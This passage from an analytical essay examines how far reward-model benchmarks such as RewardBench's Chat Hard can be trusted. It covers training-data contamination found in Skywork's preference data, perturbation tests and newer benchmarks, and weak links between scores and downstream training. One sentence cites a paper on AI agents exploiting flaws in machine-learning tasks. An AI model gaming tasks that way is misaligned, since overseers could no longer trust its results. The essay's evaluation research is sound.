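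The RewardAnything paper also introduces RABench, a test with 50 principles that RewardAnything had not seen in training. It contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to about 31,800 pairs. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of these pairs correctly, about the same as GPT-4.1. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, below the 71.3% of the language model it was trained from.

Skywork's retrained 8-billion-parameter model scores 23 points higher than FsfairX-LLaMA3 on Chat Hard, but it scored lower on this test, 63.0% against 71.4%. Both are ordinary reward models that weren't built to take written principles, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Even so, whatever Skywork's model had learned for Chat Hard didn't help it with a wider range of standards.

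RABench only partly tests whether a judge changes its preference when the principle changes. For each principle, language models wrote new answers that tried to follow it, so the judge never compares the same two answers under opposite principles. A judge could get many pairs right by recognising generally good writing, which may be how FsfairX reached 71.4%.

### Reversing the right answer

If a judge scores higher when it is given a rule, that is evidence that it can use that rule. A high score without a stated rule could come from a fixed preference that happens to match the labels, so it does not show that the judge would follow a different rule. A tester can check this only by changing the criterion so that the other answer becomes correct.

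Zeng and colleagues came close to this with a small additional set of pairs, the reversed set, whose instructions ask for unhelpful answers. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 59 pairs. With the rules in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the reversed set and 100% on a companion set with normal instructions. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat scored 99.2% on the normal set but only 5.9% on the reversed one, evidently because it kept choosing the helpful answer. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 20.3% on the reversed set, although an earlier version scored 84.7%.

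A judge may also fail because it can't work out what an unusual criterion requires. In another set, the instructions ask for sums in base 9, where 27 + 35 is 63 rather than 62. GPT-4 picked the right answer 21.3% of the time with the rules, but 93.5% of the time after it had written its own metrics and reference answer. This fuller prompt helped less with constraints on wording, where it raised the score from 46.6% to 55.6%. The instruction gave the constraint priority over quality, so GPT-4 may have been unable to check whether the answers met it.

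None of the main experiments in these papers reverses the criterion on Chat Hard. Such a test would keep both answers and judge them once under the original criterion and once under its opposite. Let $a$ be a judge's accuracy in the first run and $b$ its accuracy in the second. If the judge ignores the change, every correct verdict becomes an error and every error becomes correct, so

$$b = 1 - a, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{a + b}{2} = 50\%$$

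A judge with a fixed preference that scored 97% on the original test would score 3% on the reversed one, so only a judge that responded to the criterion could do well on both.

A version of this test that also works for ordinary reward models could use about half of Chat Hard. In Neighbor and GPTInst, the instruction that the rejected answer responds to could replace the one in the prompt. In the pair about the cube, the explanation with the formula would then be the right answer instead of "96". Someone would have to check the pairs again, since some answers may suit both instructions and Zeng and colleagues edited other answers.

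A reward model that favours polished prose would do badly on the original prompts and well after the swap, while one that penalises polished prose would do the opposite. If a model such as Skywork's kept an accuracy of about 90% in both runs, no preference for length, style or a particular writer could explain its score, because those features of the responses stay the same when the prompt changes.

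## Searches for test prompts in training data

Anyone can search public training data for a test's prompts. In September 2024, Skywork published the roughly 80,000 pairs used to train its first reward models. In October, Nathan Lambert, who had helped create RewardBench, reported in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)* that many of the prompts in those pairs overlapped with RewardBench's.

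His script lists every string of 7 to 13 consecutive words in each prompt and looks for strings that occur in both datasets. It ignores case, punctuation and one-character words. A single shared string of seven words counts as a match. The script compares only prompts, so it can't show whether the answers overlap too.

It also gives each match a score, which is the number of strings the two prompts share. If they share one unbroken run of $L$ words, and $L$ is at least 13, the score is

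$$\sum_{k=7}^{13} (L - k + 1) = 7L - 63$$

Lambert's three examples have scores of 2,128, 350 and 294, for matching runs of 313, 59 and 51 words. The longest is a request to play a kind of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Two people would not write the same 313 words independently, so both copies must come from one source. A match of seven words has a score of 1 and may be a stock phrase.

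Lambert found 673 matches:

| Part of RewardBench | Matches | Prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench Hard | 5 | 37 | 14% |
| LLMBar Natural | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 12 | 134 | 9% |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 12 | 92 | 13% |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 2 | 47 | 4% |
| LLMBar Manual | 5 | 46 | 11% |
| **All of Chat Hard** | **41** | **456** | **9%** |
| Chat | 37 | 358 | 10% |
| Safety | 65 | 740 | 9% |
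| Reasoning: mathematics | 233 | 447 | 52% |
| Reasoning: code | 297 | 984 | 30% |

Nearly four-fifths of the matches are in Reasoning. The figure for Chat Hard may be slightly too high, because the script searched six sources within Skywork's data separately and counted a test prompt once for each source that contained a match.

### How the prompts got there

Lambert traced the problem to Magpie Ultra, which supplied about a third of Skywork's pairs. To make a Magpie dataset, researchers give a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model generates a request. Magpie Ultra used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody copies test prompts in this procedure, and Lambert writes that he would never have expected overlap in such a dataset. He thinks Meta probably trained Llama on some of the prompts and the model then reproduced them, but he could not establish where each one came from.

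On this account, Skywork could have included test prompts in its training data without looking for them. Its smaller reward model may also have been trained on some of them earlier, since it is based on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the same family.

Other matches have a more ordinary explanation, since Zeng and colleagues took many of LLMBar's prompts from public training data such as Alpaca and ShareGPT. HelpSteer2, another source in Skywork's mix, also draws most of its prompts from ShareGPT. The Hugging Face profile of Saumya Malik, lead author on *RewardBench 2*, lists a file of 65 matches between HelpSteer2 and RewardBench. NVIDIA also trained its reward models on HelpSteer2, so Skywork was not the only developer whose training data had some overlap with RewardBench.

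### What 41 matches could be worth

Overlap could have directly added at most 9 points to a model's Chat Hard score, and only if the model would otherwise have missed all 41 matched pairs. A model with ArmoRM's accuracy of 76.8% would miss nine or ten of them, so getting them all right would add about two points.

Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model won 417 of the 456 pairs. Only 41 pairs had a match, so it won at least 376 of the other 415, or 90.6%. ArmoRM won 350 pairs in total, so it won at most 84.3% of those 415. Skywork's model therefore won at least 26 more pairs than ArmoRM where the search found no match.

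The matches also cannot explain most of Skywork's lead over NVIDIA's model on GPTOut, because Skywork got nine more pairs right and only two of the prompts had a match. On GPTInst, Skywork got ten more pairs right and there were 12 matches, so overlap could explain more of its lead.

Training on a prompt also gives a reward model only part of what it would need to memorise a test item, which includes two answers and a label. The test answers differ from those in the training data. For Magpie Ultra, Llama wrote five answers to each prompt, and Skywork's pairs use the answers that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest.

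If the training data had contained the question about a cube with sides of length 4, the reward model would have learned to prefer one of Llama's solutions to another, and might have learned that the answer is 96. It would not have been trained on the test's two responses, a bare number and an explanation of the general formula, or on the label for which is better. If ArmoRM had scored the wordier of Llama's solutions higher, training on this prompt could even have made the reward model more likely to choose the wrong response in the test.

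### Retraining without the matches

After Lambert's report, Skywork removed the matched pairs from Magpie Ultra and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 pairs, with the same training settings. The original dataset became version 0.1 and the new one version 0.2. Liu and colleagues give the scores before and after:

| Model | Training data | Chat Hard | Pairs won | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
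| 8B | v0.1 | 87.3% | 398 | 96.2% |
| 8B | v0.2 | 88.4% | 403 | 96.7% |
| 27B | v0.1 | 91.4% | 417 | 96.1% |
| 27B | v0.2 | 89.9% | 410 | 98.1% |

On Chat Hard, the smaller model got five more pairs right and the larger one got seven fewer, both within sampling error. On Reasoning, where the overlap was greatest, both models improved. If they had relied heavily on memorised prompts, their scores there should have fallen.

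This is the closest thing to a controlled test of direct overlap, but it is seriously weakened because Skywork cleaned only one source, which left many matches in version 0.2. Matched training prompts fell from 5,402 to 445, but test-side matches fell only from 673 to 460. On average, Skywork removed about 23 matched training prompts for each test-side match it eliminated. Many of those training prompts were probably variants of a common exercise or shared only a stock phrase with the test. Liu and colleagues inspected the matched prompts and saw no obvious difference from the rest.

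They also trained on a version without any matched pairs and describe the results as "virtually identical" to those for version 0.2. That would be the better experiment, but they don't report its scores. Even full results could not show whether overlap raised Chat Hard scores by a point or two, because the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of up to about two points.

Malik and colleagues built the Focus subset of RewardBench 2 in much the same way as LLMBar, but with previously unreleased requests from real users, so the pairs removed in version 0.2 could not have leaked its prompts. Skywork's larger model still fell from 93.2% on Focus with version 0.1 to 91.7% with version 0.2, the same 1.5-point drop as on Chat Hard. The drop on Chat Hard can therefore be explained without memorised prompts.

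Preference 700K, an older dataset, overlapped with RewardBench even more than Skywork's did. Liu and colleagues found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in it, yet models trained on it scored about 20 points lower on Chat Hard than those trained on Skywork's data. They don't say how many of the 800 prompts were in Chat Hard, so the comparison is rough, but many matches with RewardBench overall were not enough to produce a high Chat Hard score.

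None of these experiments tests the effect of training on pairs built like those in the test. Skywork kept OffsetBias in its training data when it made version 0.2.

### A warning on the leaderboard

Ai2 added a warning sign to the RewardBench leaderboard for models that it knew had trained on the overlapping data. Such a flag depends on developers disclosing their training data. In *add more contaminated models to the list*, a discussion on the leaderboard's site, a user called arielgera proposed flagging more models because their pages listed version 0.1 as training data. Lambert questioned at least one of them because its developer had just told him the model was free of overlap, but he accepted the change.

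The lack of a warning sign on a model is therefore weak evidence that its training data was clean. Skywork's first models received the warning because Skywork had published their training data, and a developer who publishes nothing about its data can avoid the warning.

### What string matching misses

A search for shared strings can flag harmless prompts. Lambert's script ignores one-character words, so it matches two arithmetic problems that differ only in a single digit. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a stricter rule for removing training prompts that overlap with writing and instruction-following tests. A training prompt is removed only if it is identical to a test prompt or if the two share both a string of words and a specific detail, such as a title or a name. This rule removed 27 of 12,999 prompts.

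The search can also miss real overlap. It can't match a prompt with fewer than seven words, even if the training data contains an exact copy. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on how AI agents exploit flaws in machine-learning tasks, cites earlier work showing that string matching misses paraphrased test items and datasets derived from a benchmark without copying its text. It also describes how a test can influence models without any shared data, when developers repeatedly check their models against it. Skywork did this when it compared loss functions on RewardBench.

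Searching a reward model's preference data also can't show whether its base model was trained on the test prompts. The base model's training text is far larger, and outsiders usually can't search it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) deals with this by using only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. RewardBench doesn't meet that rule for Skywork's smaller model, because Meta released its base model, Llama 3.1, four months after the benchmark.

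When developers keep their data private, researchers sometimes test models on slightly changed versions of a benchmark. Lambert discusses this method in his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and cautions that even a large change in score does not confirm contamination, which he calls "difficult to prove".

### Forty million undisclosed pairs

Zhilin Wang, the lead author of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference*, argued in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025) that high scores such as Skywork-Reward-V2's are hard to trust when the tests are public and the training data is private. By October 2024, nearly all the benchmarks in Skywork's comparison had published their prompts and both sets of answers. A developer could train on these or on paraphrases, and outsiders would have no direct way to find out.

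Wang's suspicion rests partly on how broadly V2 improved. It beat every earlier open reward model on seven benchmarks, even though scores on some of them barely correlate with each other. But a model that had become a better judge in general would also improve this broadly.

He also points to the effect of the base model. According to Liu and colleagues, the V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B averages 85.8 across the seven benchmarks, while the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B averages 79.3 with the same 26 million training pairs. On RewardBench the gap is 2.7 points. Llama may have been trained on some of the test material before Skywork used it, which would fit Lambert's guess about Meta, or it may be a better starting point for a reward model. Wang gives larger gaps for two of the benchmarks, 13.4 and 10 points, but these match the scores of the Llama version trained on 40 million pairs. With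 equal data, the gaps are 10.2 and 6.6 points.

Like Land and Bikel, Wang thinks that V2's training data may have overlapped with the tests, or that Skywork may have selected the data to suit the tests. He writes that without the data, there is no straightforward way to tell which explanation is right. He tested the model indirectly by altering items from another benchmark, and concluded that it had "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on test data.

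Wang's wider concern is incentives. Developers who publish their data make checks like Lambert's possible, while those who release only the finished model can gain from overlap with little risk. He compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers can't recognise bad cars and honest sellers leave. He proposes that leaderboards label every model by how much its developer discloses, so that hiding the data brings no advantage. He also proposes that some benchmarks keep their test items secret. Wang develops reward models with published data and would benefit from such a change, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives.

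Liu and colleagues used Lambert's script to remove every Skywork training example that shared a string of 13 words with the opening prompt of any test item. About 23% of the examples flagged in this round were false alarms. The filter misses copies of any prompt with 12 words or fewer, and many of LLMBar's instructions are short.

A second check dealt with that problem. It searched both prompts and answers for shared strings of 5 to 13 words, and a language model, Qwen3-235B, then filtered out matches that were only common phrases. Liu and colleagues report that none of the newly flagged examples was a real overlap. They don't say how many matches Qwen filtered out or how often it was right to do so, and nobody outside Skywork can repeat the search. More than 99% of the examples contain prompts or answers written by language models. Those models may have paraphrased test items from their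 own training data, and neither check was designed to find paraphrases.

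## Altered inputs, newer tests and use in training

Even when a model's training data is private, researchers can rewrite a test and see whether the model's accuracy survives.

### Rewording RewardBench items

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Nine of these target code, mathematics and safety, and the other nineteen apply to Chat Hard. Some of these nineteen use fixed templates to add quotation marks or a fake web address, or to put the prompt into a simple cipher. Others imitate everyday noise with typos, paraphrases by Llama 3 70B, and errors from translating a text into Spanish and back.

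One of their examples resembles a Chat Hard pair. The prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the rejected one is a full sentence that names three animals. The paraphrased prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea. Both answers are also reworded, but the chosen one still names two animals and the rejected one three.

Wu and colleagues give separate Chat Hard results only for three reward models that they trained themselves on HelpSteer2. The first had standard training, and the second also trained on paraphrased answers. For the third, they added a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently:

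$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the rating people gave the answer, $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase, and $\alpha$, set to 10, controls the strength of the penalty.

| Training | Chat Hard, original | Chat Hard, altered | Drop | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| With paraphrases as extra data | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 | 6.8 |
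| With the penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |

The standard model did little better than guessing on altered items. It had trained on a single general dataset and its Chat Hard score was already modest, so a drop this large can occur without fitting to the benchmark. Reward models seem brittle in general. The penalty roughly halved the drop, but more than half of that reduction came from a lower score on the original items. The penalty barely changed the drop from paraphrasing, the one alteration it was designed for.

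The paraphrase and typo results for ten leading models from December 2024 combine Chat, Chat Hard and Safety. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Skywork's retrained 8-billion-parameter model from 91% to 75%. The standard HelpSteer2 model lost about 9 points on the same sections, so Skywork's model was more sensitive to wording than general brittleness would suggest. But nearly half of the combined pairs are in Safety, where paraphrasing also hurt the HelpSteer2 model most, so the extra loss may have little to do with Chat Hard.

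The typo test gives some evidence against simple memorisation. Skywork's model lost only 6 points when Wu and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters in half of all words, a change that breaks up almost every long string in the original. Paraphrasing may have lowered the score more because it sometimes changes the meaning. Llama 3 wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. In GPTInst, where one phrase can determine which answer is right, a loose paraphrase could make the label wrong.

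The results for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model are harder to use because its accuracy on the unaltered items was 83%, about ten points below what its published section scores imply. Something in the setup may have lowered its accuracy even without the alterations.

The clearest case of a model relying on an artifact of how the test was built comes from mathematics. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always gives its final answer in a box, and the wrong one gives it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered the smaller Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B, another leading reward model, stayed at about 95%. Some leading models therefore relied on the format, though they could have learned this from ordinary mathematics data, where boxed answers are common. The adversarial pairs in Chat Hard have no marker this uniform. The nearest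 equivalents are the length of an answer and the quality of its prose, and none of the 28 alterations reverses either.

### Removing a redundant string

For a simpler test in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang used 154 multiple-choice knowledge items from JudgeBench, a different benchmark. Each prompt ends by asking the model to repeat the letter of its answer five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this request from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still stated its choice elsewhere, so the correct answer was still correct.

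| Skywork reward model | Original | String removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B, 26 million pairs | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| The same, retrained | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

All five models lost at least 4 points, perhaps because the repeated letter makes the final answer easier to find. The model trained on 40 million pairs had a net loss of 21 items, compared with 7 for the version trained on 26 million. If no verdicts changed from wrong to right, the difference of 14 items is nearly three standard errors. Any such changes would make the difference less certain.

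The test is good evidence that the larger dataset taught the model to rely on this format. It can't show whether that dataset contained JudgeBench items or other questions with the same instruction. The test uses knowledge questions, so it doesn't directly measure the model's Chat Hard performance. The model has the highest overall RewardBench result on record, but its Chat Hard score is harder to trust because at least one of its other benchmark scores depended partly on a formatting habit.

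### RewardBench 2 and the arithmetic of four answers

Ai2 released a successor to RewardBench in June 2025. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased requests from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts against 20 widely used tests to rule out overlap. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the right one highest. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

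Part of that drop comes from having more wrong answers to choose from. Guessing scores 50% with two answers but only 25% with four, and even a good judge has three chances to make a mistake instead of one. If a judge preferred the right answer to any single wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get all three right with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

They aren't independent, because all three involve the same right answer. If that answer gets an unusually high score, it probably beats all its rivals. A more realistic model draws every score from a bell curve of the same width and gives right answers an average that is higher by $d$:

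$$\text{accuracy with two answers} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy with four} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(s-d)\,\Phi(s)^3\,ds$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the share of it below a given value. The conversion looks like this:

| Accuracy with two answers | Accuracy with four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 90% | 78% |
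| 97% | 93% |

A judge that is right in 90% of pairs would therefore lose about 12 points even if the material were no harder. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 93.8 on RewardBench and 75.8 on RewardBench 2. By this conversion, the change of format alone would lower its score to about 86, and harder or different content would account for the other ten points or so. Much of that remaining drop comes from one of the six sections, Precise Instruction Following. Without it, the model's average would be 82.8.

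Malik and colleagues also found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for reward models from other developers than for the ones they had trained themselves. They suggested that outside developers may have optimised for the first benchmark. That is plausible, but the two groups of models differ in other ways. Malik and colleagues' models share a few base models and datasets. A comparison of 17 of them gave a correlation of 0.97, but three of the 17 had been trained on reversed preferences and scored very badly, and extreme scores like these raise a correlation.

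### New prompts for the old skill

The Focus section, with 495 items, is the closest to a new version of Chat Hard. Its wrong answers respond to slightly altered requests, as in GPTInst. One prompt asks for reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The wrong answers instead discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and American public opinion.

Unlike in LLMBar, the preferred answer doesn't usually come from the weaker writer. The answers come from one pool of eight models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, so distrusting polished prose should help little.

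Skywork's two original 2024 models still did very well, scoring 96.2% and 93.2%. A model wins an item only if it scores the correct answer above all three wrong ones, so the larger model, which scored 93.2%, must have won at least that share of the individual pairs, more than its 91.4% on Chat Hard. This is strong evidence that the models had learned to recognise answers to the wrong question, and that the skill carries over to new prompts and writers. However, the construction method is the same, and Malik and colleagues verified the method rather than every item.

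### Following precise constraints

Precise Instruction Following tests a different part of the same criterion. Malik and colleagues took 160 requests and added to each a constraint that a program can check, such as avoiding the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. Each request has four answers, only one of which satisfies the constraint. The same language model writes all four, so differences in general quality should be small. They also checked that following the constraint had not made the right answer worse.

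| Model | Chat Hard | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.4% | 93.2% | 40.3% |
| The same, retrained | 89.9% | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 96.2% | 42.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | at least 80.2% | 90.3% | 41.9% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | at least 79.8% | 91.3% | 35.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | at least 85.4% | 98.4% | 66.3% |
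| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | – | 80.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | – | 86.2% | 41.9% |

With 160 items, these constraint scores have standard errors of about four points. A score of 40% is clearly above guessing, but by the same conversion it corresponds to only about 65% when there are two answers to choose from. The leaders on Chat Hard reliably rejected answers about the wrong topic but often failed to reject answers that ignored an explicit constraint. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with the lowest Focus score in the table and the second-highest constraint score.

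A reward model may score low here because it can't check a constraint, even if it takes the constraint into account. This is especially likely when the check involves individual letters, since language models process text in larger chunks. Chat Hard rarely requires such checks, so a model could have learned a real skill from the training data that raised its Chat Hard score without getting better at checking precise constraints.

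Malik and colleagues' training experiments support this. They trained reward models from five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using either Skywork's data or a general mix of 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had judged, made for Ai2's Tülu 3 models. Averaging their best results for each base model gives:

| Section of RewardBench 2 | Tülu data | Skywork data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 73.7% | 89.0% | +15.3 |
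| Safety | 81.9% | 88.7% | +6.8 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 36.1% | 37.1% | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | 63.2% | 63.0% | −0.2 |
| Factuality | 72.8% | 61.9% | −10.9 |

Skywork's data improved Focus scores for all five base models. On precise constraints, it raised the scores of three, made no difference to one and lowered the other's by seven points. All five became worse at spotting factual errors. The data that had produced the highest Chat Hard scores of 2024 thus improved a narrow skill, and models trained on it did worse at some other skills than models trained on a more general mix.

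A second dataset gives a similar result. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that includes 2,560 pairs of answers from IFEval, a test of constraints that a program can verify. Both answers in a pair come from the same language model, and only one satisfies the constraints. The five reward models with known Chat Hard scores got between 54% and 63% of the pairs right. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which led Chat Hard at the time, scored lowest of the five. ArmoRM, nearly 15 points behind Skywork's model on Chat Hard, got 58%.

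Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 66.3% on precise constraints, which would be about 83% if it chose between only two answers. This is a large improvement on the 2024 models and seems to break the pattern, but the same model's results on a later test are much less favourable.

### Judges on a harder test in 2026

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with an average of more than five constraints each. Some involve several turns of conversation or a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer that takes priority over the user's. For each instruction, a single language model wrote all the answers. People judged which constraints each answer satisfied, except where a program was available to check.

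An answer counts as better than another only if it satisfies every constraint that the other satisfies and at least one more. With this rule, nobody has to decide whether missing a word limit is worse than missing the topic. Two annotators then checked each comparison, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted, about 71% of the total.

Judges must rank several answers, and their score is a Kendall correlation with the human ranking. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order:

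$$\tau = a - (1-a) = 2a - 1$$

where $a$ is the pairwise accuracy. A correlation of 0 means guessing, and 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order.

| Judge | No checklist | With a checklist of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.456 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 0.238 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | – |
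| RM-R1 32B | 0.052 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 0.609 |
| People | – | 0.755 |

Skywork-Reward-V2's 0.133 was the best result of any dedicated reward model, but it corresponds to ranking only about 57% of pairs correctly. The model scored only slightly higher, 0.153, on single-turn instructions alone, so the longer conversations don't explain its weakness. The instructions in IF-RewardBench have more constraints than those in RewardBench 2, and many concern style or situation, which are harder for judges to assess than counts and formats. The model may have learned to handle only simpler instructions. Its undisclosed training data may also have raised its RewardBench 2 score, and these results don't separate the two explanations.

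General language models did better with a checklist, as GPT-4 had done with explicit rules on LLMBar. Ordinary reward models normally cannot use one. The checklist also changes the task, because the judge decides on each constraint separately and the researchers add up the verdicts. Even with the checklist, judges missed many violations, and Gemini 3 Pro still did much worse than people.

Wen and colleagues also ran five judges on the older tests. They found that LLMBar and the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 were close to saturation, while IF-RewardBench was the hardest. If general judges are also close to LLMBar's ceiling, the high scores on it are hard to dismiss as the product of one developer's training data. *RubricEval*, also from March 2026, tests LLM judges at a still finer level, on individual rubric items.

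Small samples limit some direct comparisons. *Beyond Rubrics* reports scores on Chat Hard and Precise Instruction Following for the same judges, but it sets aside 100 items from each section of RewardBench 2 to develop its method. That leaves 60 of the 160 Precise Instruction Following items for testing, so a score near 50% has a standard error of more than six points.

### Training language models with the reward models

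If higher Chat Hard scores reflect better judgment, training with higher-scoring reward models might also produce better language models. Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the researchers used the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with DPO.

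The nine trained copies went to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Over six days in September 2024, the researchers collected 12,190 votes on these copies and some untrained models. Five of the nine reward models have known Chat Hard scores:

| Reward model used for training | Chat Hard | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM | 81.8% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
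| ArmoRM-Llama3 | 76.8% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.4% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 87.1% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Training with the three reward models that scored highest on Chat Hard did not improve Llama. Athene-RM-70B produced the best result of the nine reward models, 1216. These differences are modest in practice, since a 27-point lead on the chess-style scale that Chatbot Arena uses means winning about 54% of votes.

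Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the results of training. For Chat Hard alone, the five models in the table give a correlation of −0.75. With so few models, its 95% interval runs from −0.98 to +0.38, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible. The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of reward models, since noise in the votes accounts for less than a tenth of the variance between the nine trained models. With nine models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The small sample also makes PPE's own correlation of 0.77 with the training results imprecise, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.95.

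Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, used best-of-N selection, a method that takes less compute. A reward model scores N answers, here five, and the researchers assess the one with the highest score. They ranked reward models by these selected answers and found that the ranking correlated poorly with the models' ranking on RewardBench and better with their ranking on RMB, the paper's own benchmark. RMB's main results list eight ordinary reward models, the type used in this experiment. If all eight took part, a rank correlation would need to exceed about 0.74 to be clearly different from zero.

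On their benchmark's helpfulness pairs, which cover a broad set of requests from real users, three reward models scored almost the same: Starling-RM-34B got 77.4%, ArmoRM 78.7% and Skywork's smaller model 78.1%. On Chat Hard, the same three range from 57.2% to 87.3%, a gap of 30 points. However, GPT-4 labelled the helpfulness pairs, and people agreed with only 75% of a sample of its labels, so better reward models have limited room to score higher.

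Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored only 65.3% on those pairs, well below the smaller Skywork model. It also trailed the smaller model in several of PPE's tests, and its accuracy on unaltered items in reWordBench was unexpectedly low, but it ranks above the smaller model on RewardBench 2. The same technical fault may explain all three low results, in which case the model's position in the Arena table is unreliable too. Without this model, the correlation for Chat Hard is still −0.70, but this is very weak evidence because it is based on only four models.

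### How a mismatch can reverse a correlation

In the first of Malik and colleagues' larger experiments, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The Factuality section correlated most strongly, while Focus was among the weaker ones. The researchers note that none of the seven tests directly requires the skill that Focus measures.

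In the second, they used 17 of their own reward models to train a Tülu 3 language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They list each reward model's overall score on the original RewardBench next to the outcomes, which makes it possible to calculate the correlations:

| Reward models included | Number | RewardBench and best-of-16 | RewardBench and PPO |
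|---|---|---|---|
| All except the three weakest | 14 | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| Only those that match the language model | 9 | 0.52 | −0.10 |

The correlation of −0.81 doesn't show that a high RewardBench score is harmful, because it is almost entirely due to five reward models that scored between 87 and 89 on RewardBench but didn't match the language model in training. Three had a different base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two had trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. The nine that did match scored between 76 and 86 on RewardBench, yet all produced language models with almost the same average, between 59.5 and 60.7. Among these nine, the correlation was −0.10, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to +0.6.

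Frick and colleagues' nine reward models also had different base models and training data, so a similar mismatch could have contributed to their negative result. But they used DPO rather than PPO, and nobody has tested whether the mismatch matters as much with DPO.

The two models trained only on Skywork's data can be compared more closely with six others that had the same base model but used only the Tülu data. Skywork's data raised the RewardBench score from 76–79 to 87–88. In best-of-16 selection, however, its two models reached 49.2 and 50.0, below five of the six Tülu models. After PPO, they reached 57.0 and 58.5, below all six. On these tasks, at least, the data behind the high RewardBench scores made reward models slightly less useful.

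### Why a real skill might not show up

A reward model can improve training only by choosing between answers that a language model actually writes. Chat Hard concentrates on a type of error that test builders had to produce deliberately. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, rarely responds to a request about saving energy with an essay about saving water. If all 16 of its answers are on topic, a reward model's ability to reject off-topic ones doesn't help, and the outcome depends on how well it judges accuracy, reasoning and style.

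The people who judge a model's responses may also want something other than what the Chat Hard labels reward. When Zhou and colleagues asked three annotators to compare pairs from RewardBench, their choices matched only 72.4% of the Chat Hard labels. The sample had 200 pairs, of which perhaps 30 were from Chat Hard, so the figure could easily be off by 15 points. Even so, it is far below the 94% agreement among the researchers who built LLMBar, who knew what criterion to apply, unlike users who vote in Chatbot Arena.

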